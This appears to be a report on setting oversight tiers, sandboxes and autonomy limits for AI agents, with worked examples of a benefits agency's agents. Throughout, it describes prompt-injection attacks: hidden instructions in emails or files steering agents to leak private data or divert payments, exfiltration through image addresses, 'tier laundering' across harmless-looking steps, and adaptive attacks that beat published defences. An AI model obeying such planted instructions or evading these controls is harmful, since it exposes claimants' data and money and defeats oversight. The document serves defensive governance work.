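ARC has no dimension for untrusted content, so an agent that reads strangers' emails could get the same score as one that reads only staff memos. This omission is surprising because ARC's introduction describes several attacks that used hidden instructions. Prompt injection appears by name only in a separate checklist for coding assistants.

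ARC's sample scores also show how much the result depends on the assessor. Liu and colleagues scored seven typical kinds of agent and placed four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. One of the Tier 2 agents executes purchases and payments, but they gave it the lowest score for action authority, which their own definitions reserve for read-only or advisory agents. "Full transaction execution authority" should get the highest score, and that alone would have put the agent in Tier 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and may vary between users. Taking the agent's permissions directly from its accounts would make scoring somewhat less subjective.

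### Should agents do sensitive work at all?

The six agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks turns two of these facts into a yes-or-no test. The case for this restriction is that organisations can't yet be confident that graded controls work. The agencies consider current methods of evaluating agents so limited that reliably validating an agent's security is "nearly impossible". They also point out that governance designed for people doesn't always suit agents. An organisation that can't test its safeguards may believe an agent is under strict oversight when the oversight is much weaker, as the EPA did with its email filter.

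Banks nevertheless use agents for sensitive work. Bank of Singapore, part of the OCBC group, has agents that read clients' tax and property documents and draft memos on the source of each client's wealth. According to IMDA, the agents start only when a set workflow triggers them, and people make the final decisions. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a loan agent that checks an applicant's income and credit history but pauses before each change to a system. Their example at the top of their scale is a fraud model that approves or declines card payments in milliseconds, within preset rules.

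These cases show that bounded uses are practical, but they don't include the error or leak rates needed to show that those uses are safe. The fraud example is also weak support for giving such work to agents built on language models. A card-fraud model doesn't have to be a language model, and a narrow model that scores transactions doesn't take instructions from the data it processes.

In practice, the two sides differ less than they seem to. Dayos keeps its agent away from the riskiest tenth of its IT requests, such as security changes and production deployments. IMDA advises against using unmodified OpenClaw in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. The six agencies recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and they are cautious because standards and evaluation methods are still immature. The US government is on both sides, since CISA co-wrote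 the restriction while OMB's memo permits high-impact uses of AI, including decisions about benefits, under minimum safeguards.

A reasonable compromise is to treat a sensitive deployment as "not permitted" until its owner shows by testing that particular controls prevent the worst harm the deployment could do. For Agent B, the agency could plant invented addresses in test files and check whether any reach the wrong reader.

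Often it would be easier to change the facts. If the agency removed the hidden addresses before Agent B saw the files, the agent could not leak them. If Agent C could prepare payments but not release them, a malicious message alone could not move money. Agents will still need sensitive data for some work. If the agency refuses to use an agent for that work, it leaves the work to staff and older software, which have also leaked addresses and changed bank details without proper checks. The agency should therefore compare the agent's tested error rate with theirs.

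## How should those facts be combined into one tier?

After rating an agent on several facts, an organisation needs a rule for combining the ratings into one tier. Four common rules are to take the highest rating, add the ratings, multiply them, or apply a list of if-then conditions. The same ratings can place an agent in the lightest tier under one rule and the strictest under another.

Suppose the benefits agency rates each agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on task impact, data sensitivity and requested autonomy, which is how much the agent's manager wants it to do without a person involved.

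- Agent A is (1, 1, 3). A bad draft does little harm and the agent reads only public pages, but its manager wants it to run unattended.
- Agent B is (1, 3, 1). Staff check its summaries and use them only to find material in the case files, but those files hold hidden addresses.
- Agent C is (3, 2, 2). It could divert claimants' payments, and it can see their bank details. Its manager wants it to handle routine changes alone and ask about the rest.

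| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest rating | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Product | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Agents A and B tie under all three rules, yet A needs limits on unattended running and B needs its data contained. Moving the cut-offs between tiers can't separate them, because they have the same three ratings in a different order and any rule that treats the ratings alike must give them the same result. Giving data sensitivity more weight would break the tie, but the total still wouldn't show which controls each agent needs.

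### Taking the highest rating

Tier = max(task impact, data sensitivity, requested autonomy)

The federal high water mark sets a system's tier by the highest of its ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its main strength is that a low rating never offsets a high one. An owner who wants a lower tier has to justify lowering the highest rating, so a reviewer knows which rating to check.

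The rule puts (3, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3) in the same tier. It also relies on a 3 meaning the same thing on every scale. That holds for the federal ratings, where High always means severe or catastrophic harm, but not for the benefits agency's ratings, because a request for a lot of autonomy is not itself a harm. The maximum therefore puts Agent A, which can do little harm beyond writing a bad draft, in the same tier as Agent C. If the agency took the maximum of only task impact and data sensitivity, A would be in tier 1, while B and C would stay in tier 3.

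### Adding the ratings

Score = task impact + data sensitivity + requested autonomy

Canada's federal government uses a much longer sum. Its departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The current version, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 points and questions about the decision's effects for 52. The other 62 points cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The percentage of the maximum determines the level:

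| Level | Impact | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little to none | 0% to 25% |
| II | Moderate | 26% to 50% |
| III | High | 51% to 75% |
| IV | Very high | 76% to 100% |

A sum lets low scores offset high ones. A system with the maximum score for its effects and no points elsewhere would have 52 points, or 31%, which is only Level II. Severe effects would probably bring points in other areas too, but the sum doesn't guarantee it. A system with no points for data could score at most 67%, too low for Level IV however much harm its decisions did.

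Canada also gives credit for safeguards. Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover consultation, data quality, fairness and privacy. If a department gets at least 80% of those points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with 90 risk points (53%, Level III) would fall to 76.5 points (45%, Level II).

The deduction rewards departments for adopting safeguards and can lower a system by only one level. The threshold of 62 points is also fairly high. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system that helps process claims, the department had 29 mitigation points and got no deduction, though the system was at Level I anyway. But the deduction is circular in the same way as OPM's advice on hiring tools. The US federal method gives no credit for safeguards when officials rate a system.

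The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A team that knows little about its system can therefore get a lower level than a team that has investigated properly. An organisation that adapts the questionnaire for agents should give unknown answers a high score until someone finds out the correct ones.

### Multiplying the ratings

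Score = task impact × data sensitivity × requested autonomy

People multiply ratings because they usually define risk as probability times harm. Multiplication makes sense when one quantity scales the other. For instance, halving the chance of a wrong payment halves the expected loss.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for agents in financial institutions that multiplies impact by autonomy, then adds points for tools:

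R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

Impact (I) runs from 1 to 10. Autonomy (A) runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score (T) adds between 0.5 points for a tool that only reads internal data and 5 points for one that acts irreversibly, such as a wire transfer, up to a cap of 20. The highest possible R is 38. Agents with at least 28.5 go in the strictest tier, those with at least 15.2 in the middle tier, and the rest in the lightest. (Narayanan and Nagaraj call the strictest tier Tier 1, the reverse of the benefits agency's numbering.)

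An agent with an impact of 9 falls in the lightest tier if its every action needs approval. Its impact and autonomy together contribute 5.4 points and its tools at most 8, for a total of at most 13.4. Even an impact of 10 would raise that maximum to only 14. Before deployment, agents in the strictest tier have to pass tests for prompt injection, while those in the lightest need only a check on the distribution of their outputs. The approver would therefore have to catch attacks that nobody had tested for. Narayanan and Nagaraj might reply that an impact of 10 is meant for agents that act without human confirmation. But autonomy would then count twice in the score, so a promise of approval would lower both the impact and autonomy ratings.

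The cap on the tool score has a good purpose, which is to stop a harmless agent from getting a high tier just because it has many tools. One example is a document indexer with 60 read-only tools. Simply adding its tool points to its impact-autonomy product would give it 32 points, but the formula gives it 9.2, which keeps it in the lightest tier. Yet the indexer's tool score is 20, while an agent that executes trades gets 13, so the tool score is a poor guide to how dangerous the tools are.

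Narayanan and Nagaraj tried their framework on 17 simulated agents. The simulation showed how one agent's failure would block the agents that depend on it, but it could not show whether agents with higher scores do more harm.

Sums and products also treat ratings as amounts, when ratings only give an order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that people would hesitate to multiply the words "high" and "moderate" but readily multiply the numbers that stand for them. Suppose the benefits agency relabelled its three levels 1, 2 and 10, because it considers high ratings much worse than moderate ones. The levels would stay in the same order, but an agent rated 2 on everything would go from having a higher sum than Agent A (6 against 5) to having a lower one (6 against 12). The maximum and if-then conditions avoid this problem because they use only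 the order.

### If-then conditions

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, uses conditions to decide how closely people should supervise agents that write code for regulated companies such as banks. An organisation goes down the list and stops at the first condition that applies:

1. If the code affects a function that the regulator treats as strategic, such as credit approval, the task goes in the strictest tier.
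2. If the code directly affects customers, the task goes in the middle tier.
3. If the code indirectly affects customers, and either involves personal data or is irreversible, the task goes in the middle tier.
4. If confidence in the classification is below a set threshold, the task goes in the strictest tier.
5. If the code is one step away from a strategic function in the chain of software dependencies, the task goes in the strictest tier. If it is further away but still connected, it goes in the middle tier.
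6. Otherwise, the task goes in the lightest tier.

In the strictest tier, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes anything and approves the result before deployment. The middle tier requires only the second approval, and the lightest requires neither.

Conditions are easy to explain, and they can treat Agents A and B differently because each one is based on particular facts. But the result depends on their order, and Kang's order sometimes gives riskier tasks less oversight. An internal tool one step away from a strategic function goes in the strictest tier under condition 5. If the same tool also served customers directly, condition 2 would apply first and put it in the middle tier. This contradicts Kang's theorem that increasing a risk never loosens the oversight. The same problem arises when a classification is uncertain, because condition 4 protects internal tasks but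 is never applied to tasks that directly affect customers.

The list also has a gap at the end. If an agent writes an internal script that permanently deletes staff medical records, the task goes in the lightest tier as long as the classification is confident and shows no link to a strategic function. Kang describes that tier as requiring every fact to indicate low impact, but none of the conditions checks this.

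Both faults are easy to fix. The organisation can check every condition and use the strictest tier that any of them gives, and it can add a condition for sensitive data in internal tasks. Kang estimates that the scheme would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of unsupervised coding. That estimate assumes particular workloads and speeds, and no company's results support it yet.

### Keeping the ratings as a profile

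An organisation can also keep the ratings separate and choose controls for each one. Agent A, rated 3 for requested autonomy, would have limits on how long it runs and how much it does unattended. Agent B, rated 3 for data sensitivity, would have restrictions on which files it opens and where its summaries go. Agent C, rated 3 for task impact, would have its payments checked, and its two moderate ratings would call for moderate controls on its autonomy and data access. The tie between A and B no longer matters because the organisation doesn't have to reduce (1, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 1) to a single number each.

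A profile has 27 possible combinations, like the separate ratings for national security systems, but the agency has to write only nine sets of controls, one for each level of each fact. A profile is still harder than a single tier to use in a policy or a report to the board. A rule such as "Tier 3 agents need a director's approval" is easy to remember, and an auditor can count the Tier 3 agents that lack that approval.

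Separate controls can also miss dangers that come from a combination of facts, such as the one that Meta's Rule of Two forbids.

A combination of these methods seems best for the six facts that should determine an agent's tier:

- Rate task impact and data sensitivity on the same scale of harm. A harm that is hard to undo or affects many people gets a higher rating, and the agent's permissions show which harms are possible.
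- Take the higher of the two ratings as the tier.
- Raise the tier if a dangerous combination applies, such as untrusted content together with sensitive data and a way to send it out.
- Keep the full profile, including requested autonomy, and use it to choose the controls.

The tier would then determine things like who must approve the deployment, and the profile would determine what the agent's sandbox and limits have to prevent. Agent A would be in Tier 1 with a limit on unattended running, and B and C would be in Tier 3 with different controls. The federal method would probably rate the three agents Low, High and High, which matches these tiers. Nobody has tested whether this combination predicts harm better than the other rules, so the only argument for it is that it avoids their known faults.

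### Cox's critique of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that gives each combination of likelihood and severity a priority, such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that these tables can rank risks in the wrong order. Typical matrices can also correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%, because very different risks share a category.

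Krisper describes one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military safety standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent. Under the standard, the first leak is a medium risk because a one-ounce spill is negligible, and the second is a high risk because each spill is larger. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

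The errors are worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two always add up to 0.9. The matrix rates a hazard with 0.45 for both as low, even though its risk of about 0.20 is more than double the 0.08 risk of a hazard with a likelihood of 0.8 and a severity of 0.1, which it rates medium. In this pattern, every hazard rated medium has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

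This matters for schemes that multiply impact by autonomy, which are in effect risk matrices with autonomy in place of likelihood. Sensible organisations give their most dangerous agents the least autonomy, so high impact ratings will tend to go with low autonomy ratings, as in Cox's worst case.

Cox also worked out what a consistent matrix would look like. As Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains, every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one, and a small change should not move a risk straight from bottom to top. Equal risks should get the same category, at least at the extremes. Only one three-by-three matrix with three categories satisfies these conditions. It has one high cell, where both ratings are highest, five low cells, where at least one rating is lowest, and three medium cells.

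A catastrophe with the lowest likelihood would therefore get a low rating, which is reasonable if its probability is close to zero. But substituting autonomy for likelihood would base the rating on the wrong quantity, because an agent that needs approval for every action can still do harm if the approver misses something.

The high water mark avoids this kind of ranking error because it leaves out likelihood. Cox's other objections still apply, since each level covers a wide range of harms and officials have to judge severity subjectively.

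### Replies to Cox

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's points but argues that matrices need only identify the risks that deserve attention first. Talbot adds that it rarely matters whether a risk ranks third or fourth, and that most of the flaws do harm only when people use a matrix on its own. This is a fair defence of a matrix used to start a discussion, but it is weaker for oversight tiers, because a tier automatically sets an agent's minimum controls and a busy team may add nothing to them.

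*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested the critique on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were generally rarer, the condition Cox warned about, but the matrix still put the real infections in categories that matched their calculated risks. It misranked some risks only after the researchers added four artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. However, the low category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

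Krisper would replace matrices with numerical estimates that include their uncertainty. That would be better where good data exist, as they might for payment errors. But for a new agent, nobody knows how often prompt injection will succeed, and a precise-looking probability could be just as subjective as a rating of "moderate".

How an organisation presents its ratings also affects whether people understand them. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 people, in which matrices were not always better than plain text. When each level carried several times the risk of the one before, people understood the matrix better with labels such as 1, 5 and 25 than with 1, 2 and 3. An agency that prints "1, 2, 3" on its form should therefore describe in words how much worse each level is.

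### How far do raters agree?

Every rule depends on ratings that another competent person would also give. Raters can differ even about what they are rating. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* warns that there is no single correct level of detail for the issues in a matrix, so different analysts may list different priorities.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

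κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 100 agents into "low" and "high", and each calls 80 of them low. They would agree on 68 agents by chance, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By convention, values from about 0.41 count as moderate agreement and those from about 0.61 as substantial.

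Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, reports kappas of 0.58 to 0.77 for a scheme with four oversight tiers. The paper uses past incidents from the AI Incident Database, which three annotators classified for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre. The annotators rated each system's autonomy and the harm in each incident. Bahidika then used a fixed table to convert each pair of ratings into a tier, so the annotators never chose a tier themselves.

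| Annotators | Autonomy | Harm | Resulting tier | Incidents compared for tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 72 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 53 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 8 |

The last pair of annotators rated too few of the same incidents for their figures to be reliable. The kappas for the other two pairs, 0.58 and 0.77, can be roughly converted into percentages. If the annotators used the four tiers in the same proportions as the database's consensus ratings, they would agree on about 52% of incidents by chance. The kappas would then mean that they agreed on about 80% and 89% of incidents. A different annotator would therefore have put between one in nine and one in five incidents in a different tier.

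Raters would probably agree less about an agent that hasn't run yet. The annotators knew what had happened, whereas someone rating a new agent has to predict it. To classify harm, they only had to decide whether tangible harm had occurred, nearly occurred or not occurred, which is easier than deciding whether a possible harm would be moderate or severe. They were also independent of the systems they rated, while an agent's owner has a reason to prefer a lower rating.

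Autonomy had the lowest agreement in two of the three pairs, which is another reason not to let it determine the tier. To find similar weak points, an organisation can have two people from different teams separately rate the same 30 or so agents, then calculate kappa for each fact. A low kappa shows that the fact's definition needs work. Raters can still agree and both be wrong, for example if they both believe an owner's inaccurate description.

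## Should the tier attach to the agent, the task or the single action?

Agent C, which changes bank details and releases payments, belongs in Tier 3, but most of its work is harmless, such as reading messages, looking up records and drafting replies. The benefits agency could set one tier for the whole deployment, one for each task or one for each action.

### Deployments and tasks

A single tier per deployment is the easiest to audit. Federal agencies rate whole systems, so an auditor can check a list of systems against a list of ratings. But a single tier applies the same oversight to reading a file and paying a bill, so for Agent C it would be either too strict for lookups or too lax for payments.

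Attaching the tier to the task fits oversight to purpose. Agent C could work under light oversight when a claimant asks whether a payment has gone out, and under strict oversight when one asks to change an account number. This depends on the task staying as described, and people often describe tasks loosely. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that an instruction such as "triage these tickets" expresses a goal, from which the model infers a series of operations. The instruction doesn't specify, in a form that software can check, which files, recipients or tools the task includes. Permission can also outlast its purpose, so a call that was valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth.

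Information can also carry over from one task to another. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a later task in a long conversation reads from the same context that an earlier task involving credentials wrote into, with no boundary between them. A low-tier task could therefore start with secrets from a high-tier task in its context. An agency that uses task tiers should start a fresh session for each task and withdraw the previous task's permissions.

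### Four tiers for actions

Bahidika attaches the tier to the action, so one agent can move between tiers in the course of a task. The tier depends on the stakes and on reversibility:

| Action tier | Kind of action | Oversight | Example from finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic | Low stakes, reversible | Logging and periodic audits | Read an account balance |
| Notify | Medium stakes | Immediate notice, with time to revoke | Pay a scheduled bill |
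| Approve | High stakes or hard to reverse | A person agrees beforehand | Make a transfer above a threshold |
| Forbid | Catastrophic or irreversible | Prohibited, or several people must authorise it | Sign a contract with a counterparty |

Context can change the tier. An agent might send an email automatically in a test environment but need approval to send it from an executive's account. Agents are not allowed to change their own oversight settings in any context.

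The "notify" tier works only if someone can still stop the action when the notice arrives. Bahidika places non-critical emails in this tier but also describes sending an email as intrinsically irreversible, so a notice sent afterwards only records what happened. Payments suit the tier better, provided the agency holds each one for a few hours before sending it.

### The test on 177 incidents

Bahidika applied the tiers to the AI Incident Database, where 177 of 1,449 incidents had usable ratings for both autonomy and harm. Of those 177, 121 (68%) fell into "automatic", 9 into "notify", 6 into "approve" and 41 (23%) into "forbid".

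These figures are weak evidence about whether the tiers work, because Bahidika derived the tiers from harm that had already happened. The conversion table put every incident with tangible harm in "forbid", so the 41 forbidden incidents are the 41 in which tangible harm occurred. A reckless action that happened to do no damage would count as "automatic". The table also used autonomy in place of reversibility.

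Bahidika then asked whether the tiers would have prevented those 41 incidents. In 26 of them (63%), the system had medium or high autonomy, and a prohibition could plausibly have stopped the harm. The other 15 involved low autonomy, and the analysis assigns them to "notify", although the conversion table had put them in "forbid". A notice would also have been a strange remedy, because Bahidika defines low autonomy as a person approving each consequential action, and that stronger safeguard had apparently already failed.

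Of the 177 incidents, 98 involved low autonomy, and the database goes back to 1983, so most of the evidence isn't about modern agents. Bahidika, who worked alone, acknowledges assuming perfect enforcement and not estimating how many harmless actions the tiers would block. The four tiers are convenient terms for writing rules, but there is no good evidence yet that they prevent harm.

### Authorization at the moment of use

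An agent with a valid login may still not be authorized to take a particular action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes this point about credentials, and Surapani and colleagues build their approach on it. They reviewed 89 sources and concluded that software outside the model should treat each tool call only as a request and check it before it takes effect.

In the risk-tiered version of this approach, the risk of the action determines who decides:

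- For low-risk reads, the agent carries a credential with narrow permissions, and the system logs what it does.
- For medium-risk operations, the service that holds the data checks both the agent and the user it is acting for.
- For high-risk actions, the owner has to approve again. These include payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders.

A risk score can add further checks based on the action, the sensitivity of the data or system, any influence from untrusted text, the chain of delegation, and unusual behaviour. Two identical payments could therefore face different checks if one came from the agency's own schedule and the other from a claimant's email. Surapani and colleagues keep prohibitions outside the score, so a forbidden action stays forbidden however low its score.

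They offer the design as a useful pattern but report no test of it. Tracking the influence of untrusted text is also difficult, because a model mixes everything it reads into one context. They suggest a cruder rule that is easier to enforce: an agent that has read untrusted content needs fresh authorization before it writes anything.

### Harm built from harmless steps

Action tiers can miss harm that no single action causes. Bahidika calls this "tier laundering" and gives the example of an agent that reads a credentials file once and then sends 25 small web requests. Each step falls in the "automatic" or "notify" tier, but together they could leak every password in the file.

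Bahidika's proposed remedy is to examine a moving window of recent actions. Software counts things like sensitive reads and changes to data, and compares the sequence with known patterns of laundering. The next action then gets the strictest of three tiers:

Tier = max(the action's own tier, the tier of any matching pattern, the tier set by the counters)

Going over a counter's limit raises the action to at least "approve". Bahidika has not tested the detector. It recognises only patterns that someone has already described, and an attacker who knows the limits can stay below them. The counters also cover only one session, so an attacker could spread the steps over several sessions or agents.

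Other sequences do harm without leaking anything. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026), which examines how agents use web services, notes that a series of ordinary business operations can break a rule about eligibility, order or repetition. For instance, Agent C might correctly process two changes of bank details for the same claimant in a week. Each change is routine, but the pair resembles the pattern that Social Security Administration auditors searched for to find diverted benefits. Similarly, *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that individually valid spends can together exceed a shared limit.

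Pieces of information that each look safe can also reveal a protected fact when combined. Surapani and colleagues compare this problem to an old attack on statistical databases. For example, a user who may see only totals could ask for a department's payroll with and without one employee, then subtract to find that employee's pay. Agents combine information as part of their normal work, since people use them to bring together facts from many sources. Surapani and colleagues set seven requirements for authorizing agents, and existing methods satisfy the limit on aggregation least. They found methods that track where information has come from or restrict where it can go, but none that limits how much an agent may piece together for a given task.

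NIST's SP 800-60 deals with aggregation by letting officials rate a system above any of its individual information types. The same principle should apply to agents, but officials judge what a system holds when they rate it, and an agent's dangerous combination may appear only later, when someone connects another tool. Officials can also easily skip this step or fail to record it, as the auditors at the Tennessee Valley Authority found. A short list of forbidden combinations is easier to check than a general instruction to consider aggregation.

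### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes the best-known combination of permissions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Each permission is ordinary by itself, but when an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction where the agent will read it and have the agent collect private data and send it to the attacker.

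An agent can send data out in ways that are easy to overlook, such as loading an image from a web address that contains the data or showing the user a link to click. A scheme that rates each action separately would probably class loading an image as automatic. Willison also warns that people create the trifecta by accident when they connect tools from different sources. One connector for GitHub, a site where developers share code, had all three properties by itself.

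Meta based its Rule of Two partly on Willison's trifecta and partly on an older rule for the Chromium browser. That rule, in *Chromium Docs*, allows code to have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025). Meta broadened the trifecta's third property, communicating externally, to include changing state, such as deleting files or moving money.

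Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that could be tricked into forwarding a user's inbox to an attacker. Its developer can remove any one of the three properties:

- Without untrusted content, the assistant reads emails only from trusted senders.
- Without private data or sensitive systems, it runs in something like a test environment.
- Without free communication, it writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft.

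The rule lets an agent have all three properties in one session only under supervision, such as human approval. An agent may also change configuration partway through. For example, it could search the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before opening internal files. That would stop a leak, but a planted instruction would still be in the agent's context and could distort what it wrote next.

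One criticism is that the rule is too weak. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) praised it but objected to a diagram that labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change state may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The reply is reasonable, but it means the rule depends on someone correctly deciding which systems are sensitive, and owners tend to get that wrong.

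The rule also covers only one session at a time. Agent B could save a planted instruction in a summary, and an agent that reads the summary next week might treat it as trusted internal text.

In other respects the rule may be too strict. People want an email assistant so that it can read and answer strangers' messages. Meta concedes that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as background processes where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Meta also intends the rule as a stopgap, and agents have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Willison (2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models running in Claude Code's "auto mode".

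That is an impressive result, but it comes from 72 scenarios, and real attackers can keep trying new ones. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package that looked like a normal part of its job. His 2025 article summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 earlier published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for the majority.

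OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes the more cautious approach of limiting outgoing network requests, which makes it harder for a successful injection to get data out. This kind of restriction is worth the inconvenience for Agent B, with its hidden addresses. An agent that handles only public or easily replaced data could reasonably rely more on the model's own resistance to injection.

### Teams and sub-agents

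A team of agents can break the Rule of Two even if each agent obeys it. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. One agent reads suppliers' emails, another checks invoices against the firm's records, and others approve and make payments. The email agent can't pay anyone. But if an email contains a hidden instruction, the email agent may repeat it to the invoice agent, which may pass it on to the coordinator. Every message is permitted, so untrusted text can travel from the inbox towards the agents that control the money.

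*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a theoretical proof that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system. An organisation therefore has to assess a team of agents as a unit, including the routes text takes between them.

Alhindi's system makes this assessment possible by fixing each agent's tools and contacts before the team starts. The operating system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs can do, enforces these limits. In a standard set of prompt injection tests, they reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 48% to 7%. The tests used gpt-4o-mini, an old model that is fairly easy to fool, so the improvement would probably be smaller with a current one. The limits also don't stop an agent from taking a permitted action that is wrong. Alhindi notes that the approval agent could still approve a false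 invoice.

Agents can also create sub-agents to do parts of a job. Surapani and colleagues require authority to shrink at each step, so that no sub-agent receives more than its parent has. In one of their examples of what happens otherwise, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one of the emails contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the job was read-only, and the payment service makes the payment because the credential is valid.

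The safest default is to give a sub-agent its parent's oversight tier, even if it has fewer permissions, because its output returns to the parent and can influence what the parent does. A lower tier makes sense if the sub-agent has few permissions and also can't send back instructions. *L3M* (2026) describes one such sub-agent, a "quarantined reader". A program gives a suspicious web page to a new sub-agent that has no access to files or the network, and asks it one question. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and discards the sub-agent afterwards. A hostile page can still cause a wrong answer, but it can't pass instructions to the parent. If the sub-agent returned a paragraph instead, the organisation should treat the parent as having read the page itself.

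An agent's tier also has to reflect the permissions it can borrow, so a manager should not be able to keep an agent in Tier 1 by moving its dangerous tools into a helper. Limits should cover an agent and its sub-agents together. If Agent C may release 50 payments an hour and creates four sub-agents with the same limit, the group can release 250 an hour unless the payment system counts their payments together.

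Some practices for managing agents are well established, but those for multi-agent systems are still being researched, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) in their companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities. Until better methods exist, it is sensible to prohibit an agent from creating sub-agents unless its task requires them.

### A ceiling for the deployment and rules for actions

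The benefits agency can combine a deployment tier with action tiers. The deployment tier would determine who authorises the agent, how tightly the agency sandboxes it and how much it logs. It would also set a ceiling, a list of everything the agent may ever do. Named actions on that list would have stricter rules.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. The data owner sets a policy that limits what the agent's credential can expose or change. A person can approve an individual request within that policy, but cannot use the approval to reverse the owner's refusal or alter the request. A tired officer at the agency could therefore approve a bad payment, but could not give Agent C permission to edit its own logs.

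The agency should name only the most dangerous actions, because it could never rate every possible one. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories by February 2026. Any tool that isn't on the deployment's list should simply be unavailable. For Agent C, the rules might look like this:

| Action | Normal rule | Stricter rule for a sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
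| Read a message or payment record | Automatic | Stop if it opens records unrelated to its current cases |
| Prepare a change of bank details | Automatic, since nothing takes effect yet | A senior officer reviews a second request for the same claimant within 60 days |
| Put the change into effect | An officer approves it after confirming with the claimant | Stop if changes for several claimants lead to the same account |
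| Pay into an established account | Notify, and hold the payment for a day | Stop after 50 payments in an hour, including those by sub-agents |
| Make the first payment into a new account | An officer approves it | Refuse if nobody has confirmed the change of details |
| Edit logs, raise its own limits or give a sub-agent wider access | Forbid | None needed |

These rules are looser than requiring approval for every payment, because payments into established accounts need only a notice and a delay. Officers would have more time to check changes of bank details, which is where the fraud would start. The sequence rules should run in the payment system, so that they still apply if the agent starts a new session or passes the work to a sub-agent.

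Agent C has all three properties in Meta's rule, and officers would supervise its most harmful actions. The agency could also add a quarantined reader that turns each message into a form with fixed fields, such as the claimant's reference number and the new account number. The form would make it hard to pass hidden instructions to the agent. An officer would still have to contact the claimant, because a fraudster could supply their own account number in the field for the new one.

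## How tightly should agents be sandboxed and limited at each tier?

A sandbox could do a lot to keep the hidden addresses in Agent B's case files from leaking. It protects much less against Agent C, which has to change bank details and release payments in a live system and would be useless if the sandbox blocked those actions. A cap on payments protects claimants from Agent C but doesn't protect the people in Agent B's files. Each tier therefore needs minimum requirements for both sandboxing and autonomy limits, though one will usually matter more for a given agent.

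### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox can restrict an agent's access to files, networks, credentials and computing resources. Software outside the model enforces these restrictions, so they don't depend on the model following its instructions.

**Files.** The operating system checks each attempt to open or change a file and refuses those outside the permitted folders. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three settings for a folder in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. These settings confine damage to the permitted folders, but everything inside them is still at risk, since an agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite its contents.

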